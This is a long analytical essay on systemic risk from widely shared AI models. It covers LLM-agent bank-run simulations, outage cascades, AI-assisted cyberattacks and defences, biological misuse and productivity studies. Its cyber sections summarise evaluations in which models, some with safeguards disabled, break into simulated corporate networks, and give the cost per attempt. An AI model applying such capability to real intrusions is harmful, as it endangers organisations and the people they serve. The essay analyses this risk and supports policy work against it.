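Newer simulations had less comforting results. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven language models in games where every agent used the same model. In the bank-run game, 15 depositors who can see how the bank is doing decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank would survive if they stayed, but it failed in 77% of games. In a similar game about lenders who can demand early repayment, the borrower defaulted 83% of the time.

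The repeated rounds probably explain an important part of the difference. Each withdrawal weakens the bank, and more depositors leave when they see this, so the failure is a cascade within the game as well as a correlated failure. When depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%, which suggests that failure depends on the rules of a market as well as the models in it.

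The 77% figure is weak evidence of how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which a run was possible, and played only five games for each model and set of rules. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to draw the agent's action at random. An agent that reports a 5% chance in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in twelve rounds, even though it rates staying as more likely each time.

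Fu and colleagues did not run the same game with a mixture of models or with human depositors, so their study cannot show whether a shared model makes bank runs more likely. People start bank runs too. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

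## How does trouble at one provider spread to other organisations?

Suppose a provider's model goes offline. A software company uses the model in a product that reads invoices and prepares payments, so the product stops working. A building firm that relies on the product can't pay its bills, including one from a timber merchant that was counting on the money to pay wages. The merchant has never used AI and may not know that the building firm does.

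The trouble can stop at any step. The software company may be able to switch to another provider's model, a clerk at the building firm may enter the invoices by hand, and the merchant may have savings.

In an invented example, the model runs inside 200 products, and half of them can switch to another model. The other 100 have 500 business customers each, so 50,000 firms lose the service. Four in five of those firms can manage by hand, which leaves 10,000 that can't pay their bills. Each owes money to 20 suppliers, and one supplier in 50 can't cope without the payment. Another 4,000 firms are then in trouble, or 0.4 for each firm that couldn't pay.

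If those 4,000 pass on the trouble at the same rate, they affect 1,600 more, then 640, and so on, for a total of about 16,700 firms, including the first 10,000. The cascade dies out because each firm affects fewer than one other on average. If the outage lasts until one supplier in 15 runs out of money, each firm affects 1.33 others, and the cascade grows until few vulnerable firms are left. An outage ten times as long can therefore do much more than ten times the damage.

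### What decides the size of the loss

For a single firm, a rough formula is

loss = c × m × max(0, min(T, s) − b).

The outage lasts for a time T and the firm needs a time s to switch to a substitute, so the firm is without the service for whichever is shorter. The work can wait for a time b before the delay costs anything. Staff can't do a share m of the work themselves, and each hour in which none of the work gets done costs c.

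Suppose a firm needs two days to switch, can put the work off for one day, and has staff who can do three quarters of it by hand. It loses nothing in a ten-hour outage. In an outage of several weeks, it loses the equivalent of six hours of complete standstill, because it switches after two days. But a company that approves card payments can put off almost no work, because its customers won't wait. Even a short outage is expensive for it, and a substitute is useful only if it takes over almost immediately.

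The formula leaves out concentration, which matters when all of a failed provider's customers want to switch at once. If the provider handled a share q of all use, its competitors have to increase their output by q/(1 − q) to replace it. That is 11% for a provider with a tenth of the market, but 150% for one with 60%. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), the report of the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, cites an estimate that ChatGPT has over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI. Subscriptions are a poor measure of how much computing a provider does for businesses, so the increase needed if ChatGPT's provider failed could be much smaller or larger than 150%. But a firm that finds switching easy in a test, when nobody else is switching, may not find it easy when its provider fails and the other customers are switching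 too.

A large provider may also be more reliable than a small one, because it can afford spare servers and engineers who work through the night. Concentration could then mean fewer outages overall, though each would affect more people.

As models improve, staff are likely to become less able to take over the work during an outage. A firm that buys a mediocre model keeps its clerks, because somebody has to correct the mistakes. If the model improves enough for the firm to keep only one clerk in five, an outage leaves it with a fifth of its former capacity. The remaining clerks may also be out of practice. Cecchetti and colleagues point to research suggesting that people lose skills when they rely on AI, whether it assists them or replaces them.

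When a model comes back online after an outage, it can often clear a backlog of invoices in an hour, which a team of clerks could not do. For work of this kind, most of the lasting harm comes from tasks that couldn't wait.

### The CrowdStrike update

The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 is a useful precedent because its effects are well documented and it didn't involve a language model. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already installed it. They crashed whenever they started, so they couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, often in person, and some customers took days to recover.

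Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at about $500 million. Delta recovered much more slowly than other American airlines with the same fault, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with all the changes. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

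Most of these losses fell on the supplier's direct customers and the people those customers served. CrowdStrike's update stopped an airline's computers, the airline cancelled flights, and passengers missed weddings and meetings. No long chain of bankruptcies followed. The invented example shows the same pattern when a disruption is short.

An outage at an AI provider should usually be easier to end than the CrowdStrike outage. Customers reach the model over the internet, so their own computers keep working, and the service returns for everyone once the provider repairs its servers. Until then, though, they can only wait or switch providers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could repair their machines themselves, even if it was tedious.

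### When ChatGPT and Claude go down

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. For more than ten hours, many ChatGPT users, and companies that had built products on OpenAI's models, got error messages or slow answers, though some requests still went through. The reported effects were mostly inconvenience, which would fit with people using ChatGPT for work that could wait until the evening.

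A shorter outage that year, at Cloudflare, is more troubling for anyone who keeps a second chatbot in reserve. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file it used to recognise bots. The software that read the file couldn't handle the new size and crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked normally after nearly six.

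During that time many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, although the models were presumably still running. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate models, but both used Cloudflare. A firm that had paid for both services as protection against outages could have lost both at once. The system that failed was a narrow tool that only estimates whether a visitor is a bot.

Neither outage lasted long enough to test the later steps of the cascade. A business can usually survive a few hours without the model, and suppliers rarely go bankrupt because a payment arrives a day late. Autonomous agents could make short outages more harmful, because they may be halfway through a task when the model stops. For example, an agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, leaving the patient with no appointment.

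### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a US government directive on the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026 and took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Customers did not get the weeks or months of notice that providers normally give before retiring a model. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it. Access resumed on 1 July, 19 days later.

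The directive was meant to stop foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Presumably it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, who could include employees of American companies. A customer can therefore lose access to a model because of a rule aimed at somebody else.

The case provides little evidence about what happens when organisations depend heavily on a model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and it had always restricted Mythos 5 to selected users because of cybersecurity fears. Few companies can have reorganised their work around either model. Those that had tried Fable 5 could go back to the older Claude model they had used the week before, and they still had their instructions and test results for it. In the formula, T was long, but s was probably a matter of hours for most customers.

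An order covering every Claude model would have been a far more serious test. By then companies had built Claude into many products, and a customer switching to another company's model would have had to rewrite and retest its instructions. Technical outages at two companies are often unrelated, but switching to another American provider might not have helped here because the same government could restrict that provider too.

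There is better evidence of what people do when they lose a model they are used to from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a 2023 paper by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block also increased, so part of the recovery may have come from people who regained access.

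*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, their later analysis of a larger sample, had less clear results. For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, so it's uncertain whether the block reduced output overall. These programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT, which was only four months old when it was blocked, so someone who started work in 2025 might cope less well with losing it.

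### How an outage could become a financial crisis

Researchers have studied shared dependence most closely in finance, where a delay of minutes can be expensive. Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of existing AI and match them to the five sources of systemic risk they see in finance, including common exposure and leverage. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems contributes to all five. Concentration among providers and the widespread use of similar models each contribute to four.

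By contrast, they connect AI's unclear legal status with only one source, lack of substitutability. They reason that a legal decision could stop a provider from operating when its users have few alternatives. They were thinking mainly of disputes over copyright, private data and the conduct of AI systems. Six months later, a US government order removed a model within hours, though for a different reason.

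The matching is based on the researchers' judgement rather than measured losses. It also counts connections without measuring their strength. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature with two connections could be more dangerous than one with four, so regulators can't tell from the ranking where the greatest danger is.

A problem that spreads through the financial system may start outside it. If an AI system that manages an electricity grid or a telephone network fails, digital payments and trading platforms may stop too. Even a bank with excellent safeguards for its own AI could then be unable to process payments.

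A problem may also spread when investors lose confidence. Suppose several funds use the same model to help choose their investments, and someone discovers a serious flaw in it. Investors don't know which of the funds' assets are worth less than they thought, so they ask for their money back. The funds have to sell assets quickly, which lowers prices and hurts funds that never used the model. A flaw in a model can set off an ordinary run on funds or banks in this way. The damage depends on how much those institutions have borrowed and how quickly their investors can withdraw their money.

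Cecchetti and colleagues cite research suggesting that after a mistake, people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser. Some users might therefore avoid a model even after the provider has repaired it, or when their own version never had the flaw. This would prolong the disruption, which would be worst for firms that no longer have staff who can do the work.

Hidden connections make such a loss of confidence more likely. Cecchetti and colleagues compare opaque uses of AI to AIG, the American insurer that nearly collapsed in 2008. AIG had given guarantees to many financial firms, but each firm could see little of what AIG owed the others. When AIG got into trouble, they all hurried to reduce their exposure to it. Banks that don't know which model their suppliers use are in a similar position, although a software contract rarely involves sums as large as AIG's guarantees.

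### What the European Central Bank found

The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. The same issue contains a longer study of the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that a shared technology can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks.

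Supervisors often look at one activity at a time, so they can miss that different activities depend on the same model. If one bank uses a model to assess borrowers and another uses the same model to detect fraud, a review of lending would cover only the first bank, but an outage would affect both. The first bank could postpone its loan decisions until the next day, while the second would have to choose between blocking honest customers' payments and letting some fraud through.

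The ECB study also describes an indirect route through the companies that banks lend to and invest in. A bank that uses no AI can lose money if its borrowers depend on a provider that fails. EconoTimes reports that a sizeable share of companies were exposed to AI-related opportunities and risks, mainly in information technology and finance. That measure covers much more than outages, including the risk that AI makes a company's product obsolete, so it can't be used to estimate how many borrowers would miss a repayment if a provider went offline.

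The study drew on recent surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and other emerging research. Its most important recommendation for this question is probably to collect better data on AI use, because nobody can calculate the multipliers in the invented example for a real economy without a record of which institutions depend on which models.

### An insurer's view

Insurers have a direct interest in the same question because one event that affects many customers leads to many claims at once. On 23 November 2026, the insurer Zurich released *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a joint study with the University of St. Gallen. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the study describes two ways trouble could reach many organisations.

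Concentration risk comes from reliance on the same supplier. Two products from different companies may run on the same model or cloud service, and both stop if that model or service stops. Correlation risk arises when different systems keep running but make similar bad decisions.

Only concentration risk produces the kind of cascade described so far. A backup from an independent supplier can protect against that risk, but it does much less against correlated errors. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, applies this point to insurers, concluding that losses can spread even where clients use different providers.

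Systems that keep running can also pass errors from one firm to the next, and these can be harder to notice than an outage, which is obvious to everyone it affects. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent misreads an order for 100 doors as one for 1,000. The manufacturer's agent accepts the order, buys timber and reserves space on a lorry. A person checking any of these steps would probably notice the mistake, but if agents handle them all, nobody may notice until the doors arrive. Business Quarter stresses the difference between a system that gives people information to review and one with authority to start transactions or change records.

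The study is based on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so it shows what experienced people, mostly at one company, worry about. *AI Resilience* (2026), an announcement by the University of St. Gallen, warns that failures could spread across entire industries, but interviews can't establish how likely that is.

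Zurich also stands to benefit if others take the danger seriously, because an insurer that persuades its customers of a large shared risk can justify charging more or excluding such losses from its policies. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports that these risks are becoming harder for insurers to price, which would be a reason to do either. But an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, so Zurich has a better reason than most to find out which of its customers share a provider, even if its public statements lean towards caution.

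### Is switching as easy as it sounds?

AI models may be unusually easy to replace, which would limit how far trouble at one provider spreads. Several companies offer capable general-purpose models that accept instructions in plain language, so a product that consists of a model and a page of instructions can in principle send the same page to a different model. Some software does this automatically when the first model doesn't respond. By contrast, a firm that replaces its accounting system may need months to move its records.

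Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer further protection. If a hospital runs a copy on its own computers, the developer can't switch it off, and a government would find it much harder to withdraw. The hospital can keep such a model as a backup if it is good enough for the task. Models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by roughly a year or less, so such a backup could handle many of the tasks that firms already use AI for.

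This reply is convincing for drafting emails and summarising documents, where a slightly worse model does little harm. It's weaker when the output has to be right. Two models can interpret the same instructions differently, so a bank would want to test a replacement before letting it assess borrowers. Cecchetti and colleagues expect firms that have to change providers to face significant costs, but don't estimate them. A firm can pay most of these costs in advance by testing a second model and using it regularly. Many firms may not bother, because the second model costs money every month and an outage may never come.

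A firm also has to know that it depends on the model. The building firm in the first example bought invoice software, not AI, and only the software company can arrange a substitute model. Most of the British financial firms surveyed did not claim to understand their third-party AI systems in depth, which suggests that this problem is common even in a closely supervised industry. Competition among model providers doesn't help a customer whose software supplier uses only one.

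Substitutes can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable because of a problem at Cloudflare, and an open-weight model on a rented server stops if the server's owner has an outage. A firm can avoid this by running the model on its own hardware, but the hardware is expensive and would be idle most of the time. Cecchetti and colleagues add that decentralised open models could escape oversight and create exposures that nobody can predict. This is more of a problem for supervisors than for the firm, which is still better protected if a provider withdraws its model.

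Switching providers therefore makes long cascades unlikely for most of what people do with AI today, provided that only one provider fails and its competitors have spare capacity. Switching helps least with tasks that only the best model can do. When a new frontier model makes such a task possible, no other model can replace it at first, and firms probably have no staff who ever did the work by hand. Other providers may catch up within a year, but by then firms may have started to rely on a newer model for something else.

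## How does one dangerous capability become a threat to many targets?

Outages and misread dates are accidents, but people can also use a model to cause damage deliberately. Once a model can do harmful work that takes skill, everyone who can get it to do that work has the skill. A hundred such people may be enough to threaten many targets, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

Cyberattacks are the best-documented case. Taking over a company's network involves many steps, and a model has to complete them all. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. A model with a 90% chance per step completes about 3% of its attacks, and one with a 99% chance completes 72%. Doubling the number of attackers would double the number of successful attacks, but this improvement in the model multiplies it by 21. The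 increase is smaller if the model can retry a failed step, as real models often can.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a small company's network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, AISI reported.

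AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

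Attempts are also cheap. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, puts the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. AISI gives much lower costs for test runs of the same length, about $85 for two Claude Opus models and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap attempt is less likely to work, but a criminal group with $100,000 can afford a thousand attempts at $100 each. At a hypothetical success rate of one in a hundred, the group would break into ten organisations.

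### Many targets with the same flaw

Thousands of organisations run the same operating systems, browsers and open-source components, and many rely on the same security products. An attacker needs to find an unknown flaw in one of these only once to use it against everyone who has the software. The result is a correlated failure whose timing the attacker chooses.

A software maker also writes a fix only once, but every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a newly discovered flaw. Half install the fix within a week, another 4,000 by the end of the fourth week, and the remaining 1,000 later. Attackers who need four weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack would find 1,000 organisations unprotected, while attackers who need an afternoon would find nearly all 10,000 unprotected.

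The European Systemic Risk Board thinks this change has already happened. According to its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), human experts used to need days or weeks to build such an attack, whereas frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. Researchers who found a serious flaw usually gave the software maker 90 days to repair it before making it public, which worked while such discoveries were rare.

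### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a consortium of technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

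Mythos is a general-purpose model, not a hacking tool, but by the time of the announcement it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Glasswing was meant to give the software industry time to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

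Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It also limited access to two later versions, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to the announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. When the US government's order took Mythos 5 offline in June, the defenders using it lost access too.

Mythos Preview had only a short head start over other frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks, and it solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. A provider that restricts its own model can't stop competitors from reaching the same capability.

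### The warnings of July and August 2026

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes three scenarios. In the best, defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers, but they have to install fixes so often that the fixes sometimes cause outages. In the second, large banks protect themselves but some smaller suppliers do not, and an attack on a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In the worst, known flaws pile up faster than firms can repair them. Attackers then exploit the same flaw at several firms, and suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time.

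The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The ESRB accepts that frontier models will strengthen cyber defence, but expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

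On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI and asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). Frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and so undermine confidence in markets as a whole. Bailey wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Cooban, *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says*).

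These warnings are only partly independent of one another. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England and sits on the committee responsible for the Bank's July report. Aldasoro and colleagues, like the Bank, rely heavily on AISI's tests.

More importantly, the warnings are forecasts. The Bank itself noted that nobody was defending the networks in AISI's tests, so success there didn't prove a model could break into a well-defended bank. Zero Energy makes that caveat less reassuring because its security is stronger, but it is still a simulation.

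### What happened in the autumn

For some months, the forecasts did not come true. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the most prominent of the new attack tools. In early December, the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

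The clearest numbers on successful attacks, rather than attempts, come from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, an increase of at least sevenfold in the daily rate. Observers suspect that attackers used AI in many of these cases, but the figure covers all unauthorised access, and a single breach at a shared supplier can lead to many reports. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that it is generally hard to tell from breach statistics which tools attackers used, because attackers don't report their own attacks.

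The NCSC thinks the attackers are using existing methods to exploit known weaknesses. They combine automated tools that security testers built to check clients' defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen.

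If the NCSC is right, the autumn attacks look more like the result of moderate skill at a very low price, and we can learn little from them about the danger from Mythos or GPT-6.2 Astra. A company could once leave a forgotten weakness in place for years because no skilled attacker had time to look for it. That protection disappears when looking costs a few dollars. The threat therefore depends on how many attackers have access as well as on what the model can do, but still not on the number of ordinary users.

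The autumn reports of incidents in many sectors are evidence of aggregate harm, and perhaps of correlated failures where victims had the same weakness. They don't show that a single incident spread through those sectors, or that the Bank of England's worst scenario has begun. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) likewise only predicts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

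### The defenders' reply

Models that help attackers find software flaws can also help the people who fix them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England. Aldasoro and colleagues report a sixfold increase in Firefox security fixes, probably because they compare it with a different period. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. In May 2026 it published 26, and AI had found most of the underlying problems.

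Each repair permanently removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws and its maker finds most of them first, attackers with the same model should have much less to find. How much less depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the model finds 80 for each side. If it always finds the same 80, the maker repairs all of those and the attackers find nothing. If the two searches are independent, 20 flaws remain after the repairs and the attackers find 16. The overlap is probably somewhere in between, since a model searches differently each time. In this one respect, defenders benefit when everyone uses similar models.

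The number of critical flaws reported has also risen, from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The rise could be good, because people can fix flaws that are publicly listed, but a flaw is dangerous from its discovery until its repair, and finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, but had reported only 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Somebody has to check the rest, because some may be false alarms.

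Private incentives make this worse. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm that finds a flaw in shared code pays for the search, while much of the benefit goes to the code's other users. Firms may therefore search too little, which is the externality in premise 5. This gives governments a reason to fund or coordinate searches of widely used software.

### Who gains first?

Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model, and only if defenders use the time. Competing companies closed most of the gap with Mythos within weeks, but they can refuse requests, monitor customers and ban abusers. These controls are imperfect, as the trade in resold access shows. Open-weight models matter more because anyone can run them privately and remove the safeguards.

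AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos. The autumn rise in attacks fits this timetable closely enough to suspect a link, but the NCSC found that the attacks weren't novel, which suggests they didn't need a model that capable.

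Early access is also uneven. The ESRB worries that European institutions depend on providers outside the EU for access, and that small institutions can't afford the specialists needed to use these models. A small hospital benefits when a company with Mythos repairs the browser its computers use. But nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to examine the booking system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital in 2009, though attackers with a cheap model might.

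For known flaws, the speed of patching probably matters more than access to the best model. A bank can't install every fix at once, because a fix can break the systems it is supposed to protect. According to the ESRB, when too many critical fixes arrive together, a bank must either leave some flaws open or test the fixes less carefully. The CrowdStrike crash showed the damage a faulty security update can do when it goes out to everyone quickly. Attackers don't have this problem, since a failed attack does them little harm and others bear the damage it causes. The NCSC does not yet consider autonomous AI defences mature enough to rely on, so people still run much of the defence, which is slower than the attack.

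The argument against releasing the most capable models with open weights is that nobody can recall the copies. But a firm outside Project Glasswing can use an open model to search its own code for flaws without showing the code to anyone. Delaying an open release until software makers have fixed the flaws the model can find would preserve most of this benefit. However, developers in different countries would all have to agree to wait, and firms that install the fixes late would still be vulnerable.

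On current evidence, attackers seem likely to gain first against organisations that maintain their systems badly, while defenders have a good chance of staying ahead in widely used, well-maintained software. But even well-defended banks may be vulnerable through small suppliers that maintain their systems badly. The Bank of England notes that if banks rely on a few frontier models to find and fix flaws in their systems, those models become another shared dependency.

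### Biological weapons

Biological misuse could do the most harm, but it has the least direct evidence. A contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its original targets, and protecting a population takes longer than installing a software fix.

According to AISI, models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the report says it is hard to judge how much these obstacles still hold people back.

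Nobody has anything like the NCSC's incident reports to check forecasts of biological attacks against, and getting them would mean waiting for attacks to happen. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect tests of what a model can do, and the law now requires some developers to run them. Cyberattacks are a poor guide to the probability of a biological attack, because a criminal group can afford a thousand failed break-ins at $100 each, while a failed biological experiment takes time and materials and may injure the person doing it. But one successful biological attack could do so much damage that even a very small probability of it would matter more than the whole autumn rise in cyberattacks.

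## Do benefits grow with scale too, and how fast should adoption go?

Small benefits add up at scale, as rare failures do. A model that saves its users six seconds per conversation would save them about 1.7 million hours a day over a billion daily conversations. An improvement to the model also reaches everyone at once, just like a faulty update.

Some benefits don't depend on the number of users. Someone has to discover a mathematical proof or a new drug only once, and others can then use the knowledge without using it up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), mentions OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AlphaFold in protein research. A single capable user can therefore benefit millions of people, much as a single attacker can harm them.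 AlphaFold is a narrow tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, so this kind of benefit doesn't require a general-purpose model.

### Two studies of customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from a real workplace. It covers 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells software to small American businesses. An assistant built on a GPT model read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents had access to it during the study.

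The researchers compared how each agent's results changed after the agent got the assistant with how other agents' results changed over the same months. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. Customers were about as satisfied as before. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

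Managers decided when each agent got access, so the order wasn't random. In an earlier pilot, the company chose agents at random. The results were in the same direction, but only 22 agents received the assistant.

The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, marking which ones were by the company's best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. They found that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. The gain seems to have come partly from making agents more alike, which is also how a monoculture arises. If the best agents had shared a bad habit, the assistant would probably have spread it. The best agents also came to follow its suggestions more often, even though this made their work slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have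 less to learn from.

A randomised experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found smaller benefits. It covered 5,940 fairly new support agents at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, 2,895 of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1% and the time taken to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

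These averages include many chats in which agents ignored the assistant, because they used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Using the assistant shortened chats by about 4%.

The 1.1% saving is about five seconds per chat. Taobao received around 400,000 requests for such chats a day. If every request reached an agent and each chat were shortened by the same amount, customers would save about 570 hours a day.

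The top fifth of Taobao's agents got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that those who used the assistant left customers waiting longer while they dealt with other chats. An average gain can therefore hide losses among the best workers. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found a different divide in an experiment where people taught themselves a technical subject. The gains depended on how well participants could question a language model and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse.

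Both customer support studies tested models far weaker than today's, so current models could well produce larger gains. They also measured how well people did their existing jobs, which leaves out the gains from reorganising a whole company around AI.

### Productivity in the whole economy

A 15% gain in some tasks can mean a very small gain overall. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If all workers did the same and got 15% more done in that time, they would produce only about 0.6% more in a 40-hour week.

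The economist Jason Furman, who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large" (Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the related stock market boom is included. These figures measure extra spending and exclude any gain from workers using AI, so they are not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

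In July, Furman guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in total. Even on this fairly optimistic estimate, nearly all of the growth had other causes.

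The 2.1% is higher than in the 2010s, when labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004 (Syverson 2026, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*). But Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output, has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic (Fortune 2026). CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle.

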